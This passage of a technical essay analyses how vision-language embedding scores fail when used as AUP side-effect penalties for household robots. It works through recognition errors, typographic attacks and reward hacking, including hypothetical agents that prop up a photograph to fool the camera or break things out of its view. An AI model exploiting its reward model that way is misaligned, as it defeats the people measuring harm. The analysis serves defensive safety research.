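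To narrow this difference, they gave a reranker a query and five pictures ranging from an exact match to an unrelated scene, and trained the embedding model to score the pictures in the same proportions as the reranker. Accuracy on swaps rose to 64 per cent. Ordinary contrastive training treats all wrong pictures as equally wrong. The graded examples are useful for side effects because a chipped vase should score between a whole one and a pile of pieces.

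The limited size of an embedding may be partly responsible. When Song and colleagues lengthened the embeddings from 512 to 1,536 numbers, accuracy on swapped attributes rose from 59 to 62 per cent, while accuracy on replaced attributes stayed at about 77 per cent. They tried this with only one model, so the result only suggests a cause.

Long descriptions can make these errors more likely. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, built captions from lists of the objects, attributes and relations in photographs, then changed one kind of detail at a time. When captions included all three kinds, each extra attribute lowered accuracy on attributes by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Extra objects did not have this effect and often helped.

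They also split captions into single-fact statements and counted a success only if the model got every statement right. Even by this standard, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B did 12 points better with the separate statements when the captions described objects and attributes. Most other models also did better this way, but NegCLIP and CE-CLIP, which their developers had trained specifically on such distinctions, did better with the whole caption.

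Designers should therefore usually prefer "the red vase is whole" to a sentence describing everything on the shelf. Using a longer list of short sentences brings back the dilution problem. One way to avoid this is to score each sentence separately and use the lowest score as the reward for a single goal, which is then high only if every sentence fits.

Spatial relations cause a similar problem. If the goal is "the cat is inside the garden fence" and the robot leaves the gate open, the picture may still contain a cat, a garden and a fence after the cat escapes. A score that doesn't depend on where the cat is relative to the fence barely changes, although the robot may have no way to get the cat back. Such errors matter less for objects the robot can easily put back, such as a chair, because the correct penalty for moving them is small.

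Cropping the picture around each object helps with some of these distinctions. Newman and colleagues tested whether models could tell "cube left of sphere" from "sphere left of cube" in simple images. On the part of the test meant to measure generalization, CLIP's accuracy rose from 0 to 92 per cent when the representation treated the objects separately. In a similar test of matching colours or shapes to objects, it rose from 31 to 97 per cent. The same approach did not help CLIP recognise an object's condition, so this approach could protect the cat better than the vase.

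Generative models also make spatial mistakes. In an example from *Spatial4D-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 explained the relevant physics correctly but failed to notice that the liquid levels in a video of pouring were physically impossible. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, but a correct explanation is still poor evidence that a model has seen what happened.

### High scores for bad situations

A model can rank every picture correctly and still produce a weak penalty. Suppose "the vase is intact" scores 0.28 when the vase is whole and 0.22 when it is broken. The gap is $99 \times 0.06 = 5.94$, and the scale term is $100 \times 0.28 = 28$. Dividing the gap by the scale term gives a scaled penalty of about $0.21\lambda$, compared with $0.99\lambda$ for a perfect score.

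The cause is the constant part of the scores, which increases the scale term without increasing the gap. If designers subtract a baseline $b$ from every score, the scaled penalty becomes

$$\lambda\,\frac{99\,(u-v)}{100\,(u-b)}.$$

Subtracting 0.22 leaves scores of 0.06 and 0. The gap is still 5.94, but the scale term falls to 6, so the penalty returns to 0.99 times $\lambda$. The baseline must be fairly accurate, as the following values show.

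| Baseline subtracted | Score when whole | Score when broken | Scale term | Penalty divided by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 28 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.74 |
| 0.22 | 0.06 | 0 | 6 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 3 | 1.98 |
| 0.27 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 1 | 5.94 |
| 0.29 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −1 | −5.94 |

A baseline that is slightly too low weakens the penalty a little, but one that is too high can make the penalty enormous or, as in the last row, turn it into a reward for breaking the vase. A low estimate is therefore safer when designers are unsure. They can estimate the baseline for each sentence by scoring pictures in which the described goal clearly isn't met.

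The offset can determine whether the penalty is large enough to prevent a harm. With 30 perfectly scored goals, only one of which concerned the vase, the penalty for breaking it was 0.022 at $\lambda = 0.67$. This was just enough to justify a two-step detour, which reduces the agent's return by about 0.02. If all 30 goals instead score 0.28 under the no-op, the scale term is 840 and the penalty is 0.0047, so the agent would break the vase to save even a single step. Subtracting 0.22 from every score restores the penalty to 0.022.

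The averaged form has no scale term, so a constant offset doesn't affect it, but the range of each sentence's score still does. If the score for a sentence about the carpet ranges from 0.10 to 0.30, ruining the carpet counts more than three times as much as breaking the vase. Designers can correct this by dividing each score's distance from its baseline by the score's range, which turns the vase's scores into 1 and 0. But this also enlarges mistakes, so an error of 0.01 in the original score becomes 0.17.

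### How much error the penalty can tolerate

Suppose every score may be wrong by up to $e$ in either direction. Let $u$ and $v$ now be the true scores for the whole and the broken vase. A lower limit on the measured gap follows in four steps:

1. The current picture is the same whichever action the agent chooses, so its score cancels.
2. If the agent does nothing now, it can keep the vase whole from then on. Every later score is at least $u-e$, so the discounted total is at least $99(u-e)$.
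3. If the agent breaks the vase, every later score is at most $v+e$, so the total is at most $99(v+e)$.
4. Subtracting the second total from the first gives

$$Q(\varnothing)-Q(\text{break})\;\ge\;99\,(u-v-2e).$$

Breaking the vase is therefore sure to incur a penalty if the true difference $u-v$ exceeds $2e$. Otherwise it might not, because errors within the limit could make the two scores equal by moving both to their midpoint.

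With true scores of 0.28 and 0.22, the errors have to stay below 0.03. If they can be as large as 0.02, the guaranteed gap is 1.98, a third of what it would be without errors.

Recognition errors can give a harmless action a larger penalty than the one guaranteed for breaking the vase. Suppose an action makes a permanent but harmless change to the room. The true score stays at $u$, but the measured score could be $u+e$ forever if the agent does nothing and $u-e$ forever if it acts. The gap is then $198e$, or 3.96 when $e$ is 0.02, which is twice the guaranteed gap for the vase. Breaking the vase is guaranteed a larger penalty than every harmless change only if $u-v$ exceeds $4e$, so in this example the errors have to stay below 0.015.

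Recognition errors can affect the penalty much less when an action is reversible. If the agent can return to its earlier state within two steps, errors of up to 0.02 can add at most about 0.08 to the penalty, for the same reason that nudging a chair gets a low penalty. Errors that vary randomly from frame to frame are also less serious than persistent ones, because each Q-value combines many frames.

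A threshold can strengthen the guarantee. If designers give a reward of 1 for scores above 0.25 and 0 for the rest, errors below 0.03 never put a picture on the wrong side of the threshold, and this restores the full gap of 99. A badly placed threshold, such as 0.5, would weaken the guarantee by giving both pictures a reward of 0.

Yes-or-no answers can cause the same problem. If a model gives the same answer for both pictures, as in 93 per cent of the errors that Ukai and colleagues recorded, the gap is zero.

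Designers cannot work out how large $e$ is from benchmark accuracy. A model that is right about 95 per cent of pictures may be badly wrong about the rest, and the guarantee requires a limit on the error that holds in every state the agent could reach, including any that the model overrates.

### Harmless changes that affect the score

Scores also change with the agent's position, the lighting and the camera. Newman and colleagues found that cropping a picture moved its CLIP embedding more than changing the object's condition did. A robot could therefore change the score more by turning its camera than by breaking something.

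Suppose "the vase is intact" scores 0.28 from the robot's starting point and 0.24 from everywhere else. An agent maximizing this score would stay at the starting point, so each step the robot takes away from it delays the return and incurs a penalty of up to 0.04. AUP counts gains as well as losses, so each step back incurs a similar penalty. Walking 50 steps away and 50 back incurs a total penalty of about 3.1, more than half the 5.94 penalty for breaking the vase.

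Averaging over many goals makes this much worse, because a change of viewpoint can affect the score of every sentence, while a broken vase affects only one or two. If the scores of all 30 sentences drop by 0.04 away from the starting point, the average penalty is still 3.1 for the walk but falls to 0.2 for breaking the vase. The harmless walk is then penalized about 16 times as much as the damage.

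A permanent change can have the same effect in a single step. If the robot takes out the rubbish and the emptier room lowers every score by 0.02, the average penalty is 1.98, ten times the penalty for the vase. Raising $\lambda$ to protect the vase would only make the robot less likely to take out the rubbish.

Because such shifts often affect all the sentences, designers could subtract the average score of all 30 sentences from each score. This would remove the change caused by the rubbish, while the vase sentence would still drop by 0.058, compared with 0.06 without the subtraction. The method works only in the averaged form of AUP, because the adjusted scores add up to zero in every picture, which would make the scale term close to zero. Subtracting the average would also hide a disaster that lowered every score equally.

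Paired sentences and fixed cameras help here too, although the robot's body can still block a fixed camera's view.

Fine-tuning can reduce the remaining sensitivity. Koussios and colleagues trained an image encoder to give equivalent views the same score, and got their largest improvement on the simple pole-balancing task. The distance from the true reward fell only from 0.34 to 0.31 on a robotic task of reaching for a point, and from 0.30 to 0.26 on one of turning a cube. They had to choose the equivalent views separately for each environment, which would be harder in a furnished home.

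Unfamiliar rendering can affect every score at once. Unrealistic textures and a poor camera angle made it harder for Rocamonde and colleagues to teach a robot to kneel. In their hill-climbing test without realistic textures, the score was still highest at roughly the right place but changed erratically elsewhere. An agent might therefore get a reasonable score for the goal but misleading scores for the things that could go wrong. Baselines and thresholds measured in a simulator may not suit a real room, so designers would have to measure them again.

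### Small damage and written words

Some damage is too small for the encoder to detect. If a hairline crack leaves the embedding unchanged, $u$ equals $v$ and the penalty is zero for any value of $\lambda$. Recalibrating the scores cannot help, because the crack does not change them.

Ukai and colleagues compared slight and significant changes in an object's condition. GPT-4o answered every question about a pair of pictures correctly for 16 per cent of the significant changes but only 3 per cent of the slight ones. Random guessing would succeed 1.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 6 per cent on whether an object was working or switched on, and 17 per cent on its position. The goal "the stove is off" may therefore be harder to recognise than "the cupboard is closed", even though it matters more.

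Models that keep information about separate parts of the image may do better. FLAVA, which compares text with patches of the image instead of the whole, lost 7 percentage points when Newman and colleagues added close alternatives, while CLIP lost 21. For fine manipulation, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues recommend encoders that divide the image into smaller squares. Captions are less certain to help. In their tests, a captioning model described a peg as "partially inserted" when it was lying on the table, and a model that makes this kind of error could also describe a broken vase as intact.

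Text visible in a scene can make a model misidentify objects. Goh and colleagues found in 2021 that when they stuck a handwritten label on an object, CLIP classified the object as the thing named on the label. In a later benchmark called SCAM, misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 per cent, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies these typographic attacks on household robots.

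Text can cause these errors even when no attacker put it there. Suppose the vase's box, printed with the words "intact vase", is still on the shelf. If the printing raises the broken scene's score from 0.22 to 0.27 while the intact scene's score stays at 0.28, the gap falls from 5.94 to 0.99. Text can also cause false alarms. If the robot puts a permanent "broken glass" label on a recycling bin and this lowers the score for "the vase is intact" by 0.02, the robot receives a penalty of 1.98 although nothing has broken.

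Two methods reduce this sensitivity without retraining the model. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds the parts of CLIP's image encoder that respond to written text and suppresses them. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) takes a similar approach and also applies it to the image encoders inside larger vision-language models, substantially improving their answers to questions about images with misleading text. Suppressing these parts would be a poor choice for goals that depend on reading, such as "the medicine bottles have the right labels", so designers could keep the original encoder for those goals and use the modified one for goals about objects.

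### Errors, effects and remedies

| Error | Effect on the penalty | Partial remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed meaning | Far too little: 0.99 instead of 99 | List both opposites; also compute values for an agent that stands still |
| Ignored negation | Too little, or none | Use affirmative wording; subtract opposite embeddings; ask a generative model |
| Confused attributes or word order | Usually too little | Write short sentences; crop to each object; process image and text together |
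| Confused spatial relations | Usually too little, most serious when the agent cannot restore the position | Represent objects separately; ask a generative model |
| Constant offset | Too little in the scaled form | Subtract a baseline for each sentence, choosing a low estimate |
| Errors of up to $e$ | Too little for harms, too much for harmless permanent changes | Increase the true difference relative to $e$; place a threshold between the two scores |
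| Sensitivity to position, lighting or camera | Too much for harmless actions, which can swamp the penalty for real damage | Use fixed cameras and paired sentences; subtract the average score; fine-tune on equivalent views |
| Unfamiliar rendering | Either direction | Use realistic images; measure baselines and thresholds again in each setting |
| Missed fine detail | Too little, often none | Use higher-resolution or patch-based encoders |
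| Writing in the scene | Either direction | Suppress the parts of the encoder that respond to text, except for goals about labels |

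## What happens when optimization exploits the reward model

Recognition errors do more harm once an agent learns from the scores, because learning steers it towards whatever scores highly, including outcomes the model mistakenly scores too highly. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimization when the reward model is learned.

A penalty built on text goals involves two optimizations. The first estimates the auxiliary value of a goal such as "the vase is intact", which is the value of the best policy for that sentence's score. The learner therefore has to search for high scores, and some of the highest may belong to states that the model overrates. Those errors can weaken the penalty even if the deployed agent never goes near those states. The second optimization trains the main agent to do its task with as little measured penalty as possible, which favours harms that the model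 misses.

### A photograph of the vase

Suppose a fixed camera watches a room, and the description "the vase is intact" scores 0.28 when the vase is whole and 0.22 when it is broken. At a discount factor of 0.99, the gap in Q-values for breaking it is 5.94. If there is also a close-up photograph of the vase on a shelf, the robot can prop it up in front of the camera in five steps and raise the score to 0.40, whether the vase is whole or broken.

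1. If the robot does nothing now, an agent pursuing the sentence would next fetch the photograph. The score is 0.28 for steps one to five and 0.40 from the sixth step on.
2. If the robot breaks the vase now, the same agent would fetch the photograph in the same way. The score is 0.22 for steps one to five and 0.40 from the sixth step on.
3. The two futures differ only in those five steps, so the gap is

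$$0.06\,(0.99+0.99^2+\dots+0.99^5)=0.29.$$

The penalty falls by 95 per cent, although the model still scores the whole vase above the broken one. If the photograph were $k$ steps away, a fraction $1-\gamma^k$ of the original gap would remain, which is 5 per cent for five steps and 39 per cent for fifty.

The same expression applies to damage the agent can undo, such as pushing away a crate it could return by the sixth step. AUP penalizes the agent less whenever it could recover the score, whether through a real repair or a photograph.

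The scaled form of the penalty shrinks slightly more, because the photograph also raises the value of doing nothing from 28 to 39.3. With this single goal, the penalty falls from $0.21\lambda$ to $0.0074\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.67$, the agent would now break the vase to save one step.

Designers might cap every score at 0.28, the level of a real intact vase, but the gap stays at 0.29. The photograph no longer outscores the vase, but it still fully substitutes for the vase once the vase is gone. A threshold of 0.25 has the same problem, since it gives both the vase and the photograph a reward of 1 and leaves a gap of 4.9 instead of 99. An overrated state can do damage even if it scores below the real thing. For example, a photograph scored at 0.25 would still reduce the original gap from 5.94 to 3.12.

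The photograph also causes a false alarm. If the robot throws it away while tidying, an agent pursuing the sentence loses the chance to score 0.40, and the penalty is 11.3, nearly twice the correct penalty for breaking the vase. Capping the scores does fix this error, because the photograph then scores no higher than the vase, which is still there.

A better auxiliary learner makes the missing penalty worse. A learner that never finds the photograph gives the correct gap of 5.94, one that finds it half the time gives about half that, and one that always finds it gives 0.29. The learner's total reward rises from 28 to 39.3 as the gap shrinks, which looks like progress. More training therefore makes the penalty more accurate by teaching the learner to put crates back, but less accurate by teaching it to find photographs.

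Attainable utility is also defined as a maximum, so scores that are too high distort it more than scores that are too low. If the model underrates the vase from some viewpoints, an agent pursuing the goal can move to another viewpoint, and the value hardly changes. But an agent will go to a situation the model overrates and stay there, which inflates the value.

### How easily a search finds overrated states

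A deliberate search can find images that score above 0.40, which is high for CLIP. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for a single image that would fit the titles of ten famous paintings at once. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 against their own titles. An image made by adjusting pixels, with access to the model's weights, scored about 0.54 against all ten titles, although people could not recognize anything in it.

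The fooling images also scored well on related captions that the search had not targeted. One overrated state can therefore undermine many text goals at once, so adding more goals gives little protection.

A second search used only the scores, as a reinforcement learning agent does, and reached 0.32 to 0.38. It ran for 18,000 rounds with about 31 candidates each, or roughly 560,000 images, which is fewer than the million steps that the SafeLife agent spent on one auxiliary goal. A household robot has much less freedom than this search because it can rearrange a room but not set each pixel. A robot that could put pictures on a screen would be closer to the experiment.

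Image generators, which control every pixel, show the problem clearly. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined generators trained on a range of reward models, many built on encoders such as CLIP. In every setting, the generators learned to produce unrealistic visual artefacts that scored highly.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. When they optimized a language model against the smaller reward models, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

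They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the new policy's choices have moved from the original policy's. With $d$ as its square root, the true score when picking the best of many answers followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

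Ordinary noise cannot explain why the true score falls. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors were normally distributed and independent of a normally distributed true score, the true score would keep rising, only more slowly than the measured one. The fall must have another cause, such as errors that grow at the top of the scale, where the optimizer ends up.

They also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion, and that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This qualifies the point about better learners, because the danger may depend more on how far optimization goes than on the size of the policy.

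Overoptimization affects AUP somewhat differently. In the averaged form, an overestimate cancels if it is equal on both sides of the comparison. In the vase example, the photograph raises the value of doing nothing by 11.3 and the value of breaking the vase by 16.9, so the penalty shrinks by the difference. A reward model could therefore be badly overoptimized for one goal and still give a reasonable penalty, while one that looks nearly correct could give almost no penalty.

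### False positives in vision-language rewards

Agents trained on image-text scores have often done worse than agents trained without them. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested two image-text rewards in three games where the real reward is rare, using as a baseline an agent with a bonus for seeing new things. Averaged over the games, agents with the image-text rewards scored 49 and 41 per cent below the baseline. An agent with neither the bonus nor an image-text reward scored only 28 per cent below it.

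In Montezuma's Revenge, where the goal was to fetch a key and leave the room, the model rewarded the agent for falling off cliffs. Huang and colleagues traced such rewards partly to cosine similarity. The scores stayed high when they reversed a recording, negated the instruction or cut off half of what the agent had to do.

To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues built artificial reward models from perfect ones. One version withheld the reward at some of the correct places, and the other added a small one-off reward at some of the wrong places. The added rewards hurt learning more. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the games may exaggerate this effect because they require long sequences of correct actions. Still, the maximum in attainable utility creates the same asymmetry.

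Newer models have the problem too. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL to judge whether a simulated robot arm had completed its task, and trained the arm on those judgments. In an assembly task with a nut, the measured reward across the five runs combined rose during training, but the arm never actually completed the task. The model tended to classify the task as complete as soon as the arm had picked up the object.

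To address this, the researchers used a second model to generate new wordings of the instruction and kept the one that best separated finished from unfinished moments in a few demonstrations. In a can-moving task, the model had classified 26.1 per cent of the unfinished clips as successes under the original wording. The new wording reduced this to zero, but the share of finished clips classified as successes also fell, from 100 to 68.8 per cent.

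AUP would benefit from that exchange. If a yes-or-no model missed the intact vase in 31 per cent of frames at random, the gap would fall from 99 to about 68. A single lasting false positive that the agent could reach within five steps would reduce it to 4.9. But the method requires examples of failure. Demonstrations of moving a can provide many, because they include the moments before the task is finished. Recordings of a careful robot contain no broken vases, so designers would have to stage or simulate them.

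Accuracy on recorded videos gives some indication of how well a reward model will work in training. In three simulated tasks, *RoboReward* found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of robots trained with it. But when Gumbsch and colleagues used RoboReward's fine-tuned model to train robots on four other simulated tasks, none of the robots solved any of them. The model had learned from videos of real robots, so the simulated scenes may have been too unfamiliar.

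Optimizing against a reward model does not always lead to exploitation. Rocamonde and colleagues selected the version of their humanoid robot with the highest CLIP score, where overoptimization should be most visible. It still held five of the eight poses successfully every time. But the robot had little to move except its own body, and a furnished home offers many more ways to score well without achieving the real goal. They left it to later work to study how well such rewards withstand optimization.

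Larger models would probably reduce the problem but not eliminate it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on a variety of flawed rewards. Scale reduced the hacking, as did rewards that took the correct answer into account, but neither stopped it completely. Rewarding models for mentioning the right keywords as evidence gave them a new shortcut.

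### What the main agent can gain

All these agents learned directly from the scores they exploited. In AUP, the scores affect the main agent only through the penalty. Because the averaged penalty is never negative, the most the agent can gain by fooling the model is to avoid the penalty.

An agent penalized only for visible damage could still do more harm than an agent with no penalty. Suppose the shortest route breaks a cheap cup in view of the camera, and a route one step longer breaks an heirloom hidden behind the sofa. An agent with no penalty takes the shortest route and breaks the cup, but the penalized agent may break the heirloom instead if every harmless route is even longer.

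The more options an agent has, the more likely it is to find a harm that the model misses. Suppose the model has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each harm, and the penalty deters the agent from every harm the model detects. If the task offers ten harmful shortcuts, the chance that the model misses at least one is 40 per cent. With fifty shortcuts, it is 92 per cent. An agent that learns by trying them all will settle on one that the model misses, if there is one, so coverage measured on randomly chosen harms overstates how well the penalty protects against a trained agent.

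The usual training procedure gives the agent time to exploit the reward model's errors. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues froze the auxiliary Q-network before the main agent started training against it. A frozen network gives the agent a stable target, but it cannot learn from unfamiliar situations the agent discovers later. Updating the network during training would correct some of these errors, but the penalty would keep changing.

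Capping the scores would let the robot break the vase without a penalty. With a cap of 0.28, the robot can first prop up the photograph, which doesn't change the score because the vase already scores 0.28. It can then break the vase behind the photograph, and the score still doesn't change. Without the cap, propping up the photograph has a total penalty of 0.58 over the five steps, so the robot would do better to break the vase openly, for a penalty of 0.29.

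Overman and Bayati avoid the first of the two searches by scoring actions directly. They add up the reactions of several overseers, so if one misses a harm, the others can still penalize it. However, the main agent can still search for actions whose harms all of the overseers miss.

### Remedies and what they cost

The table applies several remedies to the vase example. A good penalty would be large for breaking the vase and small for the other two actions. "Hide" means putting the vase in a cupboard, where the sentence scores 0.22. The vase can be returned by the sixth step.

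| How designers calculate the value | Break the vase | Hide the vase | Throw away the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No photograph in the house | 5.94 | 0.29 | – |
| Photograph scored 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 11.30 |
| All scores capped at 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Lowest of two scores, second model gives the photograph 0.20 | 5.94 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Lowest of two scores, second model gives the photograph 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 6.59 |
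| Discount factor lowered to 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Value for an agent that stands still | 5.94 | 5.94 | 0 |

An ensemble scores each picture with several models and keeps the lowest score. In this example, it works if at least one model gives the photograph of the vase a low score, but fails if they all score it highly. Models trained on similar pictures and captions probably would, since they learned to match photographs of vases with the word "vase".

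In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this with reward models for text. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but diverged under optimization. Two models with separate pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of five outperformed single models, especially when the members were pretrained separately, which takes much more compute. Even then, the language model exploited errors common to all five, for example by writing overlong summaries.

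Taking the lowest score did worse overall than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) found no clear difference between the rules when five judges selected among 32 answers to mathematics problems. The minimum picked a correct answer 10.8 per cent of the time and the mean 10.0 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. The answers came from a weak generator, so a harder test might show a difference between the rules.

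Afrin and Shihab also explain why extra judges add so little. If $J$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is only as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Four judges in one of their tests were worth about 1.5. They prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone, because the scores would look the same if the answer really were that good. Agreement among five models that the vase is intact would therefore not rule out a photograph. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging does reduce reward hacking by bringing the combined reward closer to the true one, but this helps only with the part of the error that cancels.

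For AUP, designers could also calculate a separate penalty for each model and use the highest. A harm would then go unpenalized only if every model missed it. However, a false alarm from any one model would block a harmless action, and each model would need its own Q-networks and scores.

Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 reduces the influence of a photograph five steps away. The penalty for breaking the vase is then 41 per cent of what it would be without the photograph, instead of 5 per cent. But hiding the vase still has the same penalty as breaking it. Any horizon short enough to exclude the photograph also excludes the agent's ability to put things back, so ordinary movement is penalized heavily relative to real damage.

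Designers can restrict the auxiliary learner to behaviour similar to recordings whose scores they have been able to check. If no recording shows a photograph in front of the camera, a strictly limited learner won't use one. It also won't account for repairs that nobody recorded, so it may treat harmless changes as permanent.

A limit on KL divergence is a loose way to impose this. If the recorded behaviour would include each of the five moves needed to fetch the photograph with probability one in ten, making all five for certain adds only 11.5 nats to an episode's total divergence. A limit that leaves room for useful skills might well allow that. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had an effect like that of stopping training early, and it did not improve the true score at a given KL divergence. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that many methods of this kind remain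 open to reward hacking.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far the limit can safely grow with more data. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the improvement grew roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

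The limit should therefore rise only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the achievable improvement by about 41 per cent. The formula fitted the results very well, but it concerns reward models trained on text comparisons, and a pretrained encoder scoring a room may behave differently. If a similar formula holds for the encoder, checking more pictures would expand the safe region very slowly.

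If the designers calculate each value for a fixed policy of standing still, the calculation involves no search for high scores, so the photograph on the shelf has no effect. This also guards against the main agent's trick of propping up the photograph. Doing so raises the score of a motionless agent's continuing view from 0.28 to 0.40, which incurs a penalty of 11.9 if the designers have not capped the scores. However, AUP then no longer distinguishes reversible changes from permanent ones.

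A small library of policies, like the one Barreto and colleagues use, is a promising compromise. If the library included standing still and a few simple repairs, hiding the vase would have a low penalty again, and designers could inspect every policy to check that none exploits the scores. Anything the library cannot repair would count as permanent, so the robot would be more cautious than necessary.

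Mixing random goals with text goals can help the penalty reflect damage after a text goal has failed. A random goal has no overrated states, because its rewards have no meaning that a model could get wrong. Suppose a list has 15 text goals and 15 random ones, and only one text goal concerns the vase. With the photograph in the house, that goal adds 0.01 to the average penalty for breaking the vase. If the break also changes the value of each random goal by 0.1, the random goals together add 0.05.

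That is still only a quarter of the 0.20 the text goal would have contributed if its scores were correct. Random goals also take up half the list, which halves the weight of the text goals. Random goals' rewards may range from 0 to 1 while similarity scores differ by hundredths, so designers would have to rescale them to stop random goals from dominating the penalty for ordinary movement. The main agent can also exploit errors in the Q-networks for random goals, as it can for any other goals.

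Shared errors don't show up in the scores, so someone has to watch what the auxiliary learner does. Designers can test for these errors in a simulator by breaking the vase and then training an agent to maximize the score for "the vase is intact." No policy can make the vase intact again, so any large increase in the score means the model is overrating some state, and a short video shows which one. Designers can add images of that state to the model's examples of failure and repeat the test. With 30 such sentences, each round requires watching 30 short videos, which is much less work than labelling a million frames. The test finds only overrated states that exist in the simulator, and a learner that misses one may find it after longer training.

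## Tests that come closest to the proposal

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that scores text goals with embeddings, estimates how attainable they are, and uses the results in a full AUP penalty. Researchers have built each of these parts separately. The closest systems penalize changes that a classifier recognizes, penalize harms described in a sentence, or combine the AUP formula with language-model judges. None of them measures how well the agent could still achieve goals written in ordinary language.

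### Allowing some changes and penalizing the rest

Before AUP, Turner proposed whitelisting, in which designers list the changes they allow and the agent is penalized for all others. The agent divides a scene into objects and gives each object a probability for every class it knows, such as "vase" or "shards". If an action moves probability from one class to another and that change is not on the list, the penalty is proportional to the amount moved. For example, if an object's probability of being "vase" falls from 80 to 10 per cent and the difference goes to "shards", the penalty is proportional to 0.7. Each entry allows a change in only one direction, so a list can allow mending a vase without allowing breaking one.

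Turner tested a whitelisting agent in 100 random grid worlds of at most 5 by 5 squares, with a simulated classifier that was about 80 per cent confident in each object's true class. An ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. The whitelisting agent broke none and finished every level when the classifier had moderate noise, but it failed about ten levels with the most noise.

Whitelisting has an advantage over text goals because a gap in a whitelist makes the agent too cautious, whereas a gap in a list of text goals can leave a harm unpenalized. But the whitelist penalty ignores whether the agent could undo a change, and it misses harms that don't change an object's class, such as wiping a hard drive with a magnet. It also applies to changes that people make, so the agent has a reason to stop a resident from making any change that isn't on the list.

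Turner also sketched a version that uses embeddings. Each object is a point in a learned space, and designers store the start $u$ and end $v$ of every allowed change in a set $W$. A change from $z_1$ to $z_2$ then receives a penalty that depends on its distance from the nearest allowed change:

$$D(z_1,z_2)=\min_{(u,v)\in W}\big[d(z_1,u)+d(z_2,v)\big].$$

Turner's grid worlds did not test this version, and CLIP would probably be a poor encoder for it. If the list allows moving a cup, and the encoder represents a broken cup much like a whole one, breaking the cup would get a small penalty, because it starts from the same point as the allowed move and ends close to where that move ends.

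### Penalties for harms described in text

A simpler use of language is to describe a harm and subtract reward when it happens. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) did something similar in 25 text adventure games, using a language model's moral judgement to steer agents. The agents behaved better and made no less progress in the games.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored harms with embeddings. A user writes a rule in any wording, and GPT condenses it. A fine-tuned text encoder then embeds the condensed rule and a description of the agent's situation. If the similarity between the two embeddings exceeds a threshold, the program counts the rule as broken and gives the agent a cost of 1. Agents learned to avoid forbidden terrain in a grid world and forbidden objects in a robot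 simulation, without a hand-written cost function.

An encoder that overlooks negation may do little harm in this design, because a rule against lava and a description of an agent standing in lava mention the same hazard. However, it could raise a false alarm when the agent carefully walks round the lava. The descriptions also came from templates, so the test did not require recognising anything in an image.

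*Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (Wang, 2024) used GPT-3.5's ratings directly as an extra reward. Each item in a small grid world had a written consequence, such as "breaking a vase", which the model rated from −10 to 10. With a vase on the shortest route, an ordinary agent hit it 215 times in 300 test episodes, while the agent with the extra reward never hit it. The model's ratings mostly agreed with those of 15 people.

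The model's task was easy because Wang's program supplied a description of what would happen, and every harm in the test environment had one. The model did not have to see the vase or predict that walking into it would break it.

Adding up the ratings still failed in another level, where one path led through ten vases and the other killed a person. GPT-3.5 rated each vase −3 and the person's death −10, so the agent scored better by killing the person (−10) than by taking the path through the vases (−30). Wang corrected this by having the model compare whole paths, and the agent gradually stopped taking the path through the person. A penalty that adds up changes across text goals could fail in the same way.

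Positive ratings caused a different problem. In a third level, GPT-3.5 rated showering, eating and changing clothes in private positively, and the agent did all three, although its task was only to reach an exit. A direct reward for good outcomes can therefore encourage changes that nobody asked for, whereas AUP never rewards an agent for making extra changes.

### A driving score that did not detect danger

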